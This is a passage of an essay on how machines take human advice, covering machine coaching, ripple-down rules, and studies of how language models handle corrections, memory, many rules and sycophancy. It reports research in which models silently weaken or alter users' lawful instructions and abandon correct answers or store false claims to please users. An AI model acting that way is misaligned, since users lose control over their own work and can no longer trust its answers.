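Other researchers tried to combine advice with learning from data. In the 1990s, Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik let an observer write simple if-then instructions for a reinforcement-learning program. Their method turned each instruction into extra units in the program's neural network, and further learning could refine those units. In later work, they and their colleagues treated advice as a soft constraint, so the learner could depart from it but incurred a penalty for doing so.

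Baskar and colleagues describe a more recent example from drug design. Researchers gave neural networks logical statements about molecules, based on chemists' knowledge of features such as ring structures. These statements improved the predictions of one type of network on 71 of 73 datasets, and of another type on 63. But chemists could not understand the finished models, so they could not check how the networks used their knowledge.

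In explanatory interactive learning, the person responds to the model's reasons. Rudin describes an X-ray network that relied on the word "portable" in the images. A radiologist who saw the word highlighted could reply that it was irrelevant, and the system could then train on copies of the images with the word removed and the diagnosis unchanged. Markos, Thoma and Michael (2022), in *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches*, point out that such a correction reaches the opaque model only indirectly, as more labelled data, and the radiologist must look at new explanations to find out whether the extra training worked.

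A system can also learn to follow a coach and then manage alone. In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2021), Watkins, Darrell and colleagues did this with simulated agents in three stages:

1. They rewarded an agent for following simple hints, such as which direction to take, and used this skill to teach it more abstract ones, such as a point to head for.
2. A coach guided the agent through an unfamiliar task.
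3. A second version of the agent learned from recordings of those runs to do the task without hints.

In a medium-sized maze, agents that had learned from one kind of hint reached the target 90% of the time, compared with 73% for agents that had learned from demonstrations and 9% for agents that had learned from rewards at the same point in training. Across the mazes, coaching took about an eighth as many human interventions as demonstrations, even including the first stage. This comparison treats a hint, a reward and one demonstrated step as equal effort, which Watkins and colleagues call a strong simplification. Their trials with human coaches had only two or three runs per condition. With much longer training, rewards produced near-perfect agents in some mazes where coached agents stopped improving.

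Most of these hints are commands rather than advice, because they concern only the next move. Training makes their effect last, but the finished agent no longer contains them in a form that a person could read or withdraw.

### Machine coaching

Loizos Michael, a computer scientist at the Open University of Cyprus, developed machine coaching so that advice stays readable after the machine has accepted it. In *Acceptable Explanations through Machine Coaching* (2019), he compares the method to a chess lesson. The coach asks the pupil why she is making a move, and she explains that it is the opening and she wants to control the centre. The coach answers that reason with general advice to protect a piece when it comes under attack.

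In Michael's *Machine Coaching* (2019), the pupil is a phone assistant that decides what to do about incoming calls. It starts with six rules, given here in slightly simplified form:

- r1: From Monday to Friday, it is not a day off.
- r2: Between 9 am and 5 pm, if it is not a day off, the user is at work.
- r3: Between midnight and 6 am, the assistant may not interrupt.
- r4: If the user is at work and in a meeting, the assistant may not interrupt.
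- r5: If the user is at work, ring quietly.
- r6: If a call comes in and the assistant may not interrupt, disable ringing.

One Tuesday at 11:30 am, the user's spouse calls during a meeting and the phone stays silent. The user later asks why. The assistant finds the call and answers that it was a Tuesday, that the call came at 11:30 and that the user was in a meeting, so by r1, r2 and r4 it was not allowed to interrupt. "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" the user replies. The assistant looks up the spouse's number and adds a rule:

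- r7: If the call comes from the spouse's number, the assistant may interrupt.

It gives r7 priority over the conflicting rules r3 and r4, without changing any of the old rules. The next time the spouse calls during a meeting, r7 overrides r4, and r6 no longer applies. r5 still applies because the user is at work, so the phone rings quietly.

The assistant listed the rules it had actually used, so the user's correction addressed the actual cause of the silence. This can't be assumed when a language model explains itself. But if a neural network had decided from background noise that the user was in a meeting, the rules would not explain that judgement.

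An assistant that learned from the user's behaviour would have to wait until the user had accepted several of the spouse's calls while the phone was silenced. It might then add "unless the spouse is calling" to r6. As such exceptions accumulate, the rules become hard to read. The assistant could also draw the wrong lesson. Michael points out that if the user is overseas and the spouse often calls between midnight and 6 am, when nobody else does, the same evidence would justify dropping r3 altogether. Without r3, anyone could wake the user at night after the trip.

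His second example shows the advantage of declarative sentences. The phone rings loudly on a Saturday during a work trip abroad. The assistant explains that it saw the trip in the calendar but could not conclude that the user was at work. The user says that being abroad on a work trip counts as being at work, and this becomes r8. The user complained only about the volume, which r5 will now lower, but r8 also combines with r4 to keep the phone silent in meetings on later trips.

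Michael does not expect users to teach an assistant everything. Widely shared knowledge such as r1 could come from data, including text on the web, and coaching could then correct it where it does not fit, for example in the Middle Eastern countries where Sunday is a working day. He predicts that combining the two methods would work better than using either alone, but leaves testing this to a future study.

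### The learning guarantee

Michael also proves that a coached machine can learn efficiently, under conditions that he states exactly. The coach has a private policy, which is a set of if-then rules with priorities between those that conflict. For each case, the machine presents the rules it used, and the coach can make four kinds of objection:

- Unrecognised: the machine used a rule that is not in the coach's policy.
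- Superfluous: one of its rules contributes nothing in this case.
- Incomplete: it left out a rule that the coach would have used and that applies here.
- Indefensible: the coach has a counterargument that defeats the machine's reasoning.

The remark about the spouse is a counterargument, and the remark about the work trip adds a missing rule. If none of the four objections applies, the coach gives no advice.

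The machine starts without any rules. After each objection it deletes the rule at fault or adds the one the coach supplied, and it ranks an added rule above any existing rules that conflict with it. It stops once it has gone through a certain number of cases in a row without an objection. Let h(x) be the reasoning that the finished machine gives for a case x. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, the following then holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

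Pr(the coach objects to h(x)) ≤ ε

The time the machine needs grows polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of the cases and the size of the coach's feedback rule, so it does not grow exponentially as the policy gets longer. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, there is at least a 99% chance that the user will object to no more than one decision in 20.

Probability determines how many calls in a row must pass without an objection. If the user would object to more than 5% of calls, the chance of 90 random calls passing without an objection is below 1% (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099). But the machine may revise its rules many times, and each version could pass by luck. With up to 20 versions, requiring a run of 149 calls keeps the overall chance of this below 1%.

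The proof assumes that the coach's policy stays the same, that rules of this kind can express it, and that the rules' priorities put them in a single order. The coach must follow the protocol without mistakes, and later cases must come from the same distribution as the coaching cases. The coach must also check the machine's reasons every time, even when the machine acted correctly, whereas the phone's owner asks for reasons only after something has gone wrong.

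The machine learns to satisfy this particular coach. Michael intends this, because he wants explanations that convince the person who hears them. A user may be happy to switch the phone off at night but unconvinced if the assistant's reason is that it reduces their carbon footprint. It also means that if the coach has a bad policy, the machine will learn to follow it.

### Simulated coaches and a real pathologist

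Markos and colleagues studied how many corrections a coach needs in practice, using 132 artificial policies that each gave yes-or-no answers based on up to 20 facts. Computer programs acted as the coaches. They saw examples of a policy's decisions but not the policy itself, much as people cannot recite all the rules they live by.

About 10 to 20 pieces of advice were often enough for fairly good performance. The most cautious coach gave advice with many conditions attached. Its pupils almost never gave a wrong answer, though at first they often gave none, and by the end they answered an average of 93% of new cases correctly. Broader advice worked faster but caused some errors, most of which later advice corrected. Two other coaches, which used a cruder search for advice and ignored the pupil's explanations, left many errors uncorrected.

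The artificial policies were simpler than the phone assistant's. Each answer depended on a single rule, whereas the phone assistant combined four rules (r1, r2, r4 and r6) to stay silent.

Markos and colleagues give three reasons for not using human coaches. Most people are not fluent in formal logic. Researchers cannot observe a person's policy directly, so they cannot measure how well the machine has learned it, and there may be no policy that fits everything the person says. People also get tired and inconsistent in long experiments. These reasons are sensible, but they concern conditions the proof depends on, so the simulations could not test whether people meet those conditions.

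The best evidence with a human adviser comes from PEIRS, a system much older than machine coaching. Baskar and colleagues describe how it interpreted laboratory results in chemical pathology in the early 1990s. It showed a pathologist its conclusion and the sequence of rules behind it. If the pathologist rejected either and supplied a correction, the system added or changed a rule to fit.

PEIRS started with about 200 rules and had 950 after about 120 working days, or roughly six new rules a day. The pathologist had no previous programming skills. In routine use, the system interpreted around 500 reports a day. It reached the right conclusion for the right reasons in about 92% of cases, and the remaining 8% would come to about 40 reports a day.

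The method, known as ripple-down rules, became a commercial product. One later system had acquired about 3,000 rules by 2013 and had interpreted the biochemistry reports of some 7 million patients over about nine years. It stayed in use until October 2022.

PEIRS shows that an expert can build a large and useful system by correcting its reasons one case at a time. Baskar and colleagues give no figures for a system trained on labelled reports, so PEIRS does not show that correcting reasons takes less of the expert's time than labelling would. The task also suited the method, since laboratory values are already in a form that rules can use.

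### Mistaken advice

Imagine that the physician's software works in the same way as the phone assistant and starts with one rule:

- c1: If a diabetic patient is to receive a steroid, warn.

She adds her advice, which takes priority:

- c2: If the course is short and someone monitors the patient's blood sugar, do not warn.

A month later she prescribes a short course to a patient who spent part of last winter in hospital with dangerously high blood sugar. A nurse is monitoring him, so the software stays silent. Her advice was too broad, and she corrects it:

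- c3: If high blood sugar put the patient in hospital within the past year, warn.

Now all three rules work together. But if she had given c3 before c2, the newer c2 would have outranked c3, and the software would have produced no output about this patient until she noticed and repeated c3. Michael's proof allows for such repairs, and the machine eventually gets the priorities right. Still, because the newest rule wins, machine coaching loses some of the freedom from order that McCarthy valued in declarative sentences.

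She may also never notice that a warning is missing, because nothing appears on the screen. Unnecessary warnings do annoy her, so if she gives advice only when something bothers her, her corrections will tend to remove warnings, including some that her patients need.

Michael accepts that advice can be wrong. He recommends coaching for repetitive everyday tasks where mistakes have no critical consequences, which rules out letting the steroid software act alone. For critical tasks, including medical ones, he wants the machine to present its argument and a person to make each decision.

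A machine could also question the advice. Baskar and colleagues note that in some well-known methods of learning from explanations, the machine never disputes what the human says. Their own protocol lets either side refute the other, and they cite a robot scientist that found a gap in researchers' account of yeast metabolism. Before accepting c2, the clinic's software could take the simpler step of applying the rule to last year's prescriptions and showing the physician which warnings would have disappeared. If one of those warnings concerned a similar patient, she would see the problem before it affected anyone.

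### Conflicting advisers

If a colleague in the same clinic wants a warning for every diabetic patient, the software follows whoever advised it last, and it may switch back and forth for as long as they disagree. Michael's proof does not cover this case because it assumes one coach with one fixed policy. A phone assistant can avoid the problem by keeping separate rules for each user. A clinic could do the same for preferences such as how often to repeat a reminder, but patients with the same risk should get the same protection whichever physician they see, so someone has to decide whose advice the software follows.

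Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, argues that a machine must be able to receive explanations to give good ones, and that it should receive them from the people it gives explanations to. This makes sense for a phone, but not for a bank's lending software. Marta, the loan applicant, should get an explanation from the bank and may correct facts about herself, but she should not be able to teach the software to approve everyone who has just changed jobs. The lending rules have to come from people who are accountable for the bank's decisions.

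### Skill that people cannot put into words

McCarthy himself remarked that mathematicians and stockbrokers cannot put all their skills into words, even though they work entirely with symbols. A radiologist may recognise a tumour without being able to say what distinguishes it from a harmless shadow, and so cannot give the machine a rule, however willing they are to advise it. Michael limits coaching to tasks in which users can express their reasons.

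The limit is less severe than it appears, because a coach doesn't have to write down a whole theory in advance. Michael relies on psychological research suggesting that people are lazy and biased when they construct arguments alone but demanding when they judge someone else's. When a machine gives a reason for a wrong conclusion, the coach has something specific to object to. The pathologist who worked with PEIRS supplied some 750 rules this way, and might not have thought of many of them if asked to write them from scratch.

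For perceptual tasks, Michael proposes in the magazine ERCIM News dividing the system in two. A neural network recognises basic concepts in the raw data, and coachable rules combine them into decisions. The Covid program had a similar structure, with neural networks that looked for signs such as cloudy areas and a readable decision tree that drew the conclusion. In such a system, a radiologist could advise on which signs point to Covid. But if the network missed a cloudy area, it would need more training. The advice would also help only if the network's label "cloudy" matched what the radiologist meant by the word.

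### The work of coaching

One piece of advice can replace many labels. Michael notes that if a user tells the assistant to block calls during work meetings, that single sentence covers every future call of this kind. Giving the advice is therefore a small part of the work. Most of it is reading the machine's reasons, which the proof requires the coach to do in every case. A user who receives five calls a day would need a month to complete the final run of 149 calls without an objection.

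Michael suggests that the system could work alone for a while and then present some of its decisions for review, or only those that turned out badly. This is far more practical, but reviewing only failures will miss decisions that were right for the wrong reasons, which coaching is supposed to catch. He also describes how researchers could use questionnaires, reaction times or pupil size to measure the mental effort of coaching. In 2022, Markos and colleagues still left the question of whether people would find coaching easy to future work.

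As the rules accumulate, their interactions become harder to foresee. The assistant's r7 also overrides r3, so the spouse's calls will now ring at 3 am, although the user was thinking only of meetings. A careful user could spot this among eight rules, but with 3,000, even an expert would need the software to work out what a new rule changes.

Coaches also need a way to state their advice. Markos and colleagues wanted people to give it in ordinary language and have a program translate it into rules, but in 2022 they knew of no robust way to do the translation. Language models now accept any sentence the physician types, but their later decisions may not follow it.

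## How well language models take advice

The physician can type her advice into a chat window: "Don't warn me about short courses of steroids if someone is monitoring the patient's blood sugar." A language model will probably restate this correctly and promise to follow it. Within a single conversation, such a model comes close to McCarthy's advice taker. Whether it really is one depends on four abilities, and a polite reply demonstrates none of them:

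- Understanding: the model works out what she means, including how long a "short" course is.
- Application: it stays silent about an asthma patient on five days of prednisone whose diabetes nurse phones every morning, although his record uses none of her words.
- Retention: it still does so next month, in a new conversation.
- Judgement: it notices when the advice is wrong or too broad, as it was for the patient who had recently been in hospital with high blood sugar.

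### Where the advice goes

Talking to a language model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training. Each time it answers, the model works from the text of the conversation. For advice to last beyond that conversation, someone has to store it or train the model on it.

| Route | How long it lasts | How far it reaches | What it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Until the conversation ends | Later answers in the same conversation | Other answers in that conversation |
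| Stored notes | Until someone edits or deletes them | Later conversations in which the system retrieves the note | Tasks the advice was not meant for |
| Standing instructions | As long as they stay in the file | Every task that starts by loading the file | Other instructions, once there are many |
| Further training | Until later training changes it | Everyone who uses the model | Unrelated knowledge and behaviour |

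### Correction within a conversation

The simplest test of whether a model takes advice is to correct it after a wrong answer and let it try again. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models in *Feedback Friction*. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution, explained each mistake. The researchers masked the answer if it appeared in the explanation. They repeated the cycle up to ten times.

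The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then stalled. The researchers compared them with an ideal model that used all the good feedback it received. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, even the best performers stayed 15 to 25 points below this ideal, or roughly five to seven problems. On a set of hard science questions, they stayed 3 to 8 points below it.

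Explanations helped far more than feedback that only marked an answer wrong. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the competition problems with explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than with that feedback alone.

An automated grader then sorted the problems that the two versions of Claude never solved. In a check, its labels matched human ones 96% of the time. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model did not use clear, correct feedback. Jiang and colleagues could not explain why. The models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject and the number of reasoning steps made no clear difference, and different models kept failing different questions.

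Some of these failures may come from a lack of skill rather than resistance to advice. No model got above 20% on multiplication under unfamiliar rules, and even a perfect explanation won't help a model that can't do the calculation. But on multiple-choice questions, the models often repeated one or two answers they had already been told were wrong, and avoiding those takes no special skill.

These models are old, but newer ones still do this to some extent. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while new clues ruled out their earlier answers. Fourteen open models repeated the refuted answer 29.0% to 65.0% of the time, and four frontier models, including GPT-5.4, did so 14.7% to 29.4% of the time. For three models, deleting their own earlier replies worked about as well as the user saying the answer was wrong. A physician whose correction the model keeps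 ignoring may therefore do better to start a new conversation than to argue.

Earlier examples can also make a model less likely to follow an instruction. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (2026) describes models that shift from following an instruction to continuing a contrary pattern in the preceding text, and reasoning delays the shift but doesn't prevent it. If the physician's conversation already contains 40 steroid warnings, the model may continue that pattern instead of following her one-sentence instruction.

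A conversation can also change how a model represents facts internally. In an experiment from *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the user ended a misleading conversation about chakras by asking the model to review its answers critically. The request moved the model's internal representations only part of the way back towards the correct answers.

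### Notes that outlast the conversation

Many AI systems can save notes and look them up later, but they first have to recognise which remarks to save. *Decision Context* (2026) gives the example of a user who adds, almost in passing, that amounts of money should carry the USD symbol. That remark applies to all future work, though it sounds much less forceful than "Skip the warning, he's in agony", which concerns only one patient. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps corrections out of permanent storage if they matter only to the current task.

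A model can also retrieve a note without acting on it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 cases in which a coding agent's behaviour had conflicted with a user's correction. They built 19 new tasks from some of these cases and tested whether six models followed 29 preferences that the task descriptions did not mention.

| What the model had to work with | Preferences respected |
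|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| A memory tool that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks on the model's work | 70.1% |

The models often acknowledged a correction, or even repeated the rule in their plan, and then broke the rule. They failed to apply advice they had understood and retained.

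Zhou and colleagues therefore built a system that turns each correction into a rule with its own scope, conditions and exceptions. Like machine coaching, it keeps the advice readable, but where possible it also prepares a check for the rule, runs it on later work and sends back work that fails for revision. After learning from simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol with this system violated 39.2% of the applicable preferences on one set of tasks, compared with 81.5% with the best competing memory system and 100% without memory. On travel planning, the gap between the two systems was much smaller (12.6% against 15.6%). The quality of the work stayed about the same. The simulated users had fixed preferences, so the experiment did not test what happens when people change their minds or contradict themselves.

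Memory also preserves bad advice. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that accept a user's false claim, save it and rely on it in later chats. Two turns of explicitly correcting the notes reduced failures in those chats from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent program and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another. Retracting the claim in conversation helped less. One strong instruction before the agent wrote its notes helped as much as the two turns of editing, so it is worth taking care over what the agent saves.

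### Many rules at once

Standing instructions avoid the retrieval problem because the model reads them before every task, but they tend to accumulate. Illingworth (2026), in *Anthropic Wrote 8,500 Rules for Its AI*, quotes a report by Anthropic on its own standing instructions, which grew from a few hundred in July 2025 to 8,500 by July 2026.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) measures how many rules a model can handle by giving it meaningless texts and rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the limit fell to 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is small and outdated, so current models can presumably handle more.

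Even 95% is less impressive than it sounds if every rule matters. Suppose a model follows each of n rules with probability q, and its mistakes are independent. Then

chance of following all n rules = qⁿ

If a model follows each of 38 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it has only a 14% chance of following them all. To follow all 38 rules 95% of the time, it would have to follow each one 99.87% of the time. Some rules are also harder to follow than others. In tests of single instructions in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time.

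Shortening the list of rules does not necessarily solve the problem. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models did no better with only the relevant rules than with all 29, so the number of rules was not the main cause of their failures. But a system with thousands of rules can hardly avoid selecting among them, and it may leave out the one that matters.

### Training on what users write back

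Developers can also use people's replies to train the model itself. In the method of *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), nobody has to rate the answers. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. The training program calculates how likely each word of the answer was before the complaint and how likely it would have been if the model had seen the complaint first:

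signal = ln p(word | question and complaint) − ln p(word | question)

If the complaint lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.05 (invented numbers), the signal is ln(0.05/0.6) ≈ −2.5, and training makes the extra words less likely. Words that the complaint makes more likely get a positive signal.

The lesson then stays in the model without taking up space in the conversation, and it applies to every user. That is appropriate when the model has ignored a clear instruction, but not when the lesson is one physician's policy on steroids. The method also relies on the model's judgement, because a user who wrongly rejects a correct answer also produces a training signal. If the model tends to give in to such complaints, training on them could strengthen that tendency.

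Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that training a model on new knowledge can also overwrite old knowledge. The research they cite also shows that directly editing a model's stored facts works for a handful of facts, but further edits start to harm its performance on unrelated questions. McCarthy's phrase "education by brain surgery" fits this route better than the other three.

### How far a model should move

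Suppose a model is 70% sure of one of two answers and an adviser prefers the other. How much the model should change its mind depends on how often the adviser is right. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer and q the adviser's accuracy. By Bayes' rule, its confidence after hearing the adviser disagree should be

c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

If the adviser is right 80% of the time, this gives

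0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%

and the model should switch. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, the result is 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61%, and the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. It should switch exactly when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

The calculation assumes that the model's 70% is well calibrated and that the adviser is equally reliable whichever answer is right. It also assumes that, given which answer is right, the adviser's errors are independent of the model's opinion. This last assumption fails if both learned from the same textbook, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the model and the 80% adviser are both right in 65% of cases, not the 56% that independence implies. They then disagree in only 20% of cases, and the model is right in a quarter of those, so its confidence in its answer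 should fall to 25% when they disagree.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested models in almost exactly this situation. A model chose between two latitudes for a city and was then shown another model's answer and that model's stated accuracy. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set both its answer and its accuracy. They focused on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google.

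When Gemma could not see its own first answer, it gave far too much weight to disagreement:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Gemma should switch if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When an adviser who was only guessing, and so was right 50% of the time on a two-way choice, disagreed with Gemma, the model usually switched to the adviser's answer unless it was more than 77% sure of its own. On average, opposing advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. Advice that agreed with Gemma had roughly the right effect.

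After contrary advice, Gemma switched its answer in 39.2% of cases when its first answer was visible, compared with 85.0% when it was hidden. Showing the answer also made Gemma more confident, although it added no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers that were visible to them. The same model can therefore reject a good correction and accept a bad one.

In the clinic, the physician usually offers more than an opinion. If she adds that a nurse checks the patient's blood sugar every day, the model should reconsider the case with this new information, and her average accuracy matters much less.

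### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. In a common test, a model answers a question correctly and is then asked "Are you sure?", which gives it no reason to change its answer. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that chat models then abandoned 10% to 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording.

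More recent results vary just as widely. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used only questions that each model had shown it could answer. Empty pushback changed 0.8% of these answers for Gemma 2 9B, 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, although the Gemma figure is based on very few changed answers.

A wrong suggestion can do more harm when it comes with an argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability exercises after a user had suggested a wrong answer. When the suggestion included a justification written by another model, performance fell by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for two simpler kinds of suggestion. Some of the best models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, became highly vulnerable. A model that accepts a plausible argument may have evaluated it incorrectly rather than deferred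 to the user, but the result is the same for the physician.

Sycophancy benchmarks measure different things. As *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) explains, SycEval varies the strength and timing of a single objection, SYCON-Bench counts how many rounds of pushback a model withstands, and ELEPHANT measures how far a model goes to protect the user's self-image. Each uses fixed wording, so a model's score may partly depend on that wording.

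Most tests also count only the correct answers that a model abandons. The same "Are you sure?" may prompt it to fix a wrong one, and Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both. Let p be the model's accuracy before the challenge, r the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it gives up. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)·r − p·k

As with the physicians and their software, the challenge helps if it leads to more corrected answers than spoiled ones. This happens when the model's starting accuracy, p, is below r/(r + k), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it gives up. The small model Qwen3-4B started at 66.0%. With room for a long reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and gave up 13.6% of its right ones. This put the break-even point at 76%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. When Lee limited the reply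 to 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), the model corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and gave up 8.4% of its right ones, and accuracy fell slightly.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports the opposite, that empty challenges lead models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference. A model can find a mistake in its reasoning by checking it again, but thinking for longer won't supply a fact it never learned.

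Lee's results also show that making a model less sycophantic can make it less likely to correct its mistakes. When he altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it giving in, it no longer gave up any right answers, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. This experiment gave the model no room to reason, and all Lee's models were small. Still, a developer who measured only how often the model gave up right answers would have missed the drop in corrections.

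Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Many attribute it to training on human approval, since people tend to reward agreement. But a 2022 study found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before this training, while a later rerun on OpenAI's models found little or no sycophancy at that point. Developers can reduce sycophancy by changing what they reward if approval training is the main cause, but that may not be enough if models also learn it from ordinary text.

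### Whose advice should count

The physician's advice can be a claim or an instruction. "Short courses are safe" is a claim, and the model should weigh it against the evidence. "Don't warn me about short courses" is an instruction, which the model may have to follow even if it would otherwise give the warning. A sycophantic model accepts claims without checking them against the evidence, while other models treat instructions as open to question and override them with a different response.

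In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or changed the instructions in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When challenged over 65 of these changes, the Claude models admitted in 75.4% of cases that they had substituted their own judgement, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but users can't reject a change they don't know about, and the models could have raised their concerns separately.

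OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, is a public description of how its models should behave, including whose instructions they should follow. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. In the clinic, the hospital would be the developer and the physician a user. Her advice could change how often the software repeats a reminder, but it could not remove a warning that the hospital required for every patient with a recent emergency.

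OpenAI says it does not want models to decide which instructions benefit humanity, because the company would then be settling moral questions on a very broad scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sums up the approach as warning people about a mistake but letting them make it. Under the Spec, models should also consider how a user might respond on learning of consequences they had overlooked, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. The software should therefore tell the physician that her rule would silence a warning for the patient who was in hospital last winter, then let her decide, within the hospital's limits.

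OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and it should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the same level or a higher one. If the physician dismisses ten warnings in a busy week, for example, the software must not conclude that the hospital's rule no longer applies to her. To avoid sycophancy, the model also should not adopt a point of view because it thinks users want to hear it, though they can ask for a particular one.

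OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet these goals. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested compliance with an earlier version of the Model Spec using 596 short prompts. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own. The prompts covered simple everyday situations, not long conversations or attempts to trick the model. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

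Advice is hard to follow when two physicians at a clinic disagree about steroid warnings, because both are users and neither outranks the other. The hospital can settle this with its own instruction, but only if it knows about the disagreement, and software that quietly adapts to each physician would hide it.

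## Communicating in ordinary language

The physician's advice about short courses of steroids helps only if the software applies the word "short" to the same courses as she does. A language model will answer her in fluent English either way. Suppose she means up to a week, but the model treats three weeks as short. Its reply, "Understood, I won't warn you about short courses", is true, but the communication has failed, and she may not find out until a warning she expects doesn't appear. Communication succeeds if the software acts on what she means and she has good reason to believe that it will.

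### Common ground

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation know that they both know and accept. Psychologists call the work of building it grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding In Communication*, give the example of Alan, who wants to know whether Barbara and her husband own a car. According to the usual theory of speech acts, he has asked her this simply by saying the words. For Clark and Brennan, his contribution is incomplete until both have reason to believe that she understood it well enough for their present purpose. People use several kinds of remark to get there:

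- Acknowledging: "OK", or just an answer that fits.
- Checking: "By short, do you mean up to a week?"
- Following up: "Who monitors him at weekends?"
- Repairing: "No, I meant the whole course, not the daily dose."

How much of this a conversation needs depends on its purpose and its medium. Friends gossiping can let a misheard name pass, but a caller asking for a phone number needs every digit, and a physician discussing a dose needs the same precision. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* notes that people writing letters or emails put more into each message before checking that the other person has followed, because every exchange takes time. A chatbot answers in seconds, so it could work in small steps like a speaker, but many chatbots write replies as long as letters.

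People also leave much unsaid. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that listeners fill the gaps by assuming the speaker is cooperating, which means saying enough but not too much, saying what they believe, keeping to the point and speaking clearly. Suppose the physician asks whether a patient can safely take steroids and the software answers, "His last blood sugar reading was normal." She will assume that the reading is recent, because an old one would hardly be relevant. If it is two years old, the answer misleads her even though it is true. The software must draw such inferences too. If she replies to a warning with "A nurse phones him every morning", it must infer that she considers the warning unnecessary.

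### A shared vocabulary

All this assumes that people and AI systems have words for the same things. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) that an AI system needs a vocabulary of human concepts for talking to people, whatever it uses internally. Without one, people would have to learn the machine's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images, videos and recordings of movement. Raw data can be enough to point out a tumour, but to convey her rule about steroids with it, the physician would have to show the software many records and hope that it picked up the right pattern. People invent words even for skills they perform largely by feel, such as moves in basketball.

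Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether intelligence requires symbols, and they want a symbolic vocabulary to supplement other means of communication. A neural network could keep its own representations and translate them into familiar words. The translation will be approximate, so the explanation may not be entirely faithful.

They describe several problems in building such a vocabulary. Suppose the physician tells her software not to warn her about "stable" patients.

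First, someone has to supply the concept. It could come from users, developers or documents in the field, and many systems could share one collection of concepts to spread the work. Letting the system invent its own concepts would not solve the problem, since people may not understand its categories.

The system must then recognise stable patients in its data. Developers can train a classifier to do this, using patients whom the physician has marked as stable or unstable. People mostly agree on how to use everyday words, so labels from a large group of strangers are usually good enough for those, but specialist words need labels from specialists. Any such classifier makes mistakes, so the system should allow for them or check doubtful cases with the physician.

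A missing concept is the hardest problem to notice. For example, the physician may call patients stable only if they also live with someone who would notice a crisis, which the records do not show. Software that has only age, weight and blood sugar data may apply the closest match instead, such as "under 70". Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want a system to stay somewhat uncertain about any interpretation it has learned. In one of their projects, the system infers that its vocabulary is incomplete if it cannot answer a user's why-question with the concepts it has. It could then highlight the relevant part of an image to help the user name what is missing. They see this as an extension of model reconciliation in which the two sides must agree on words as well as facts.

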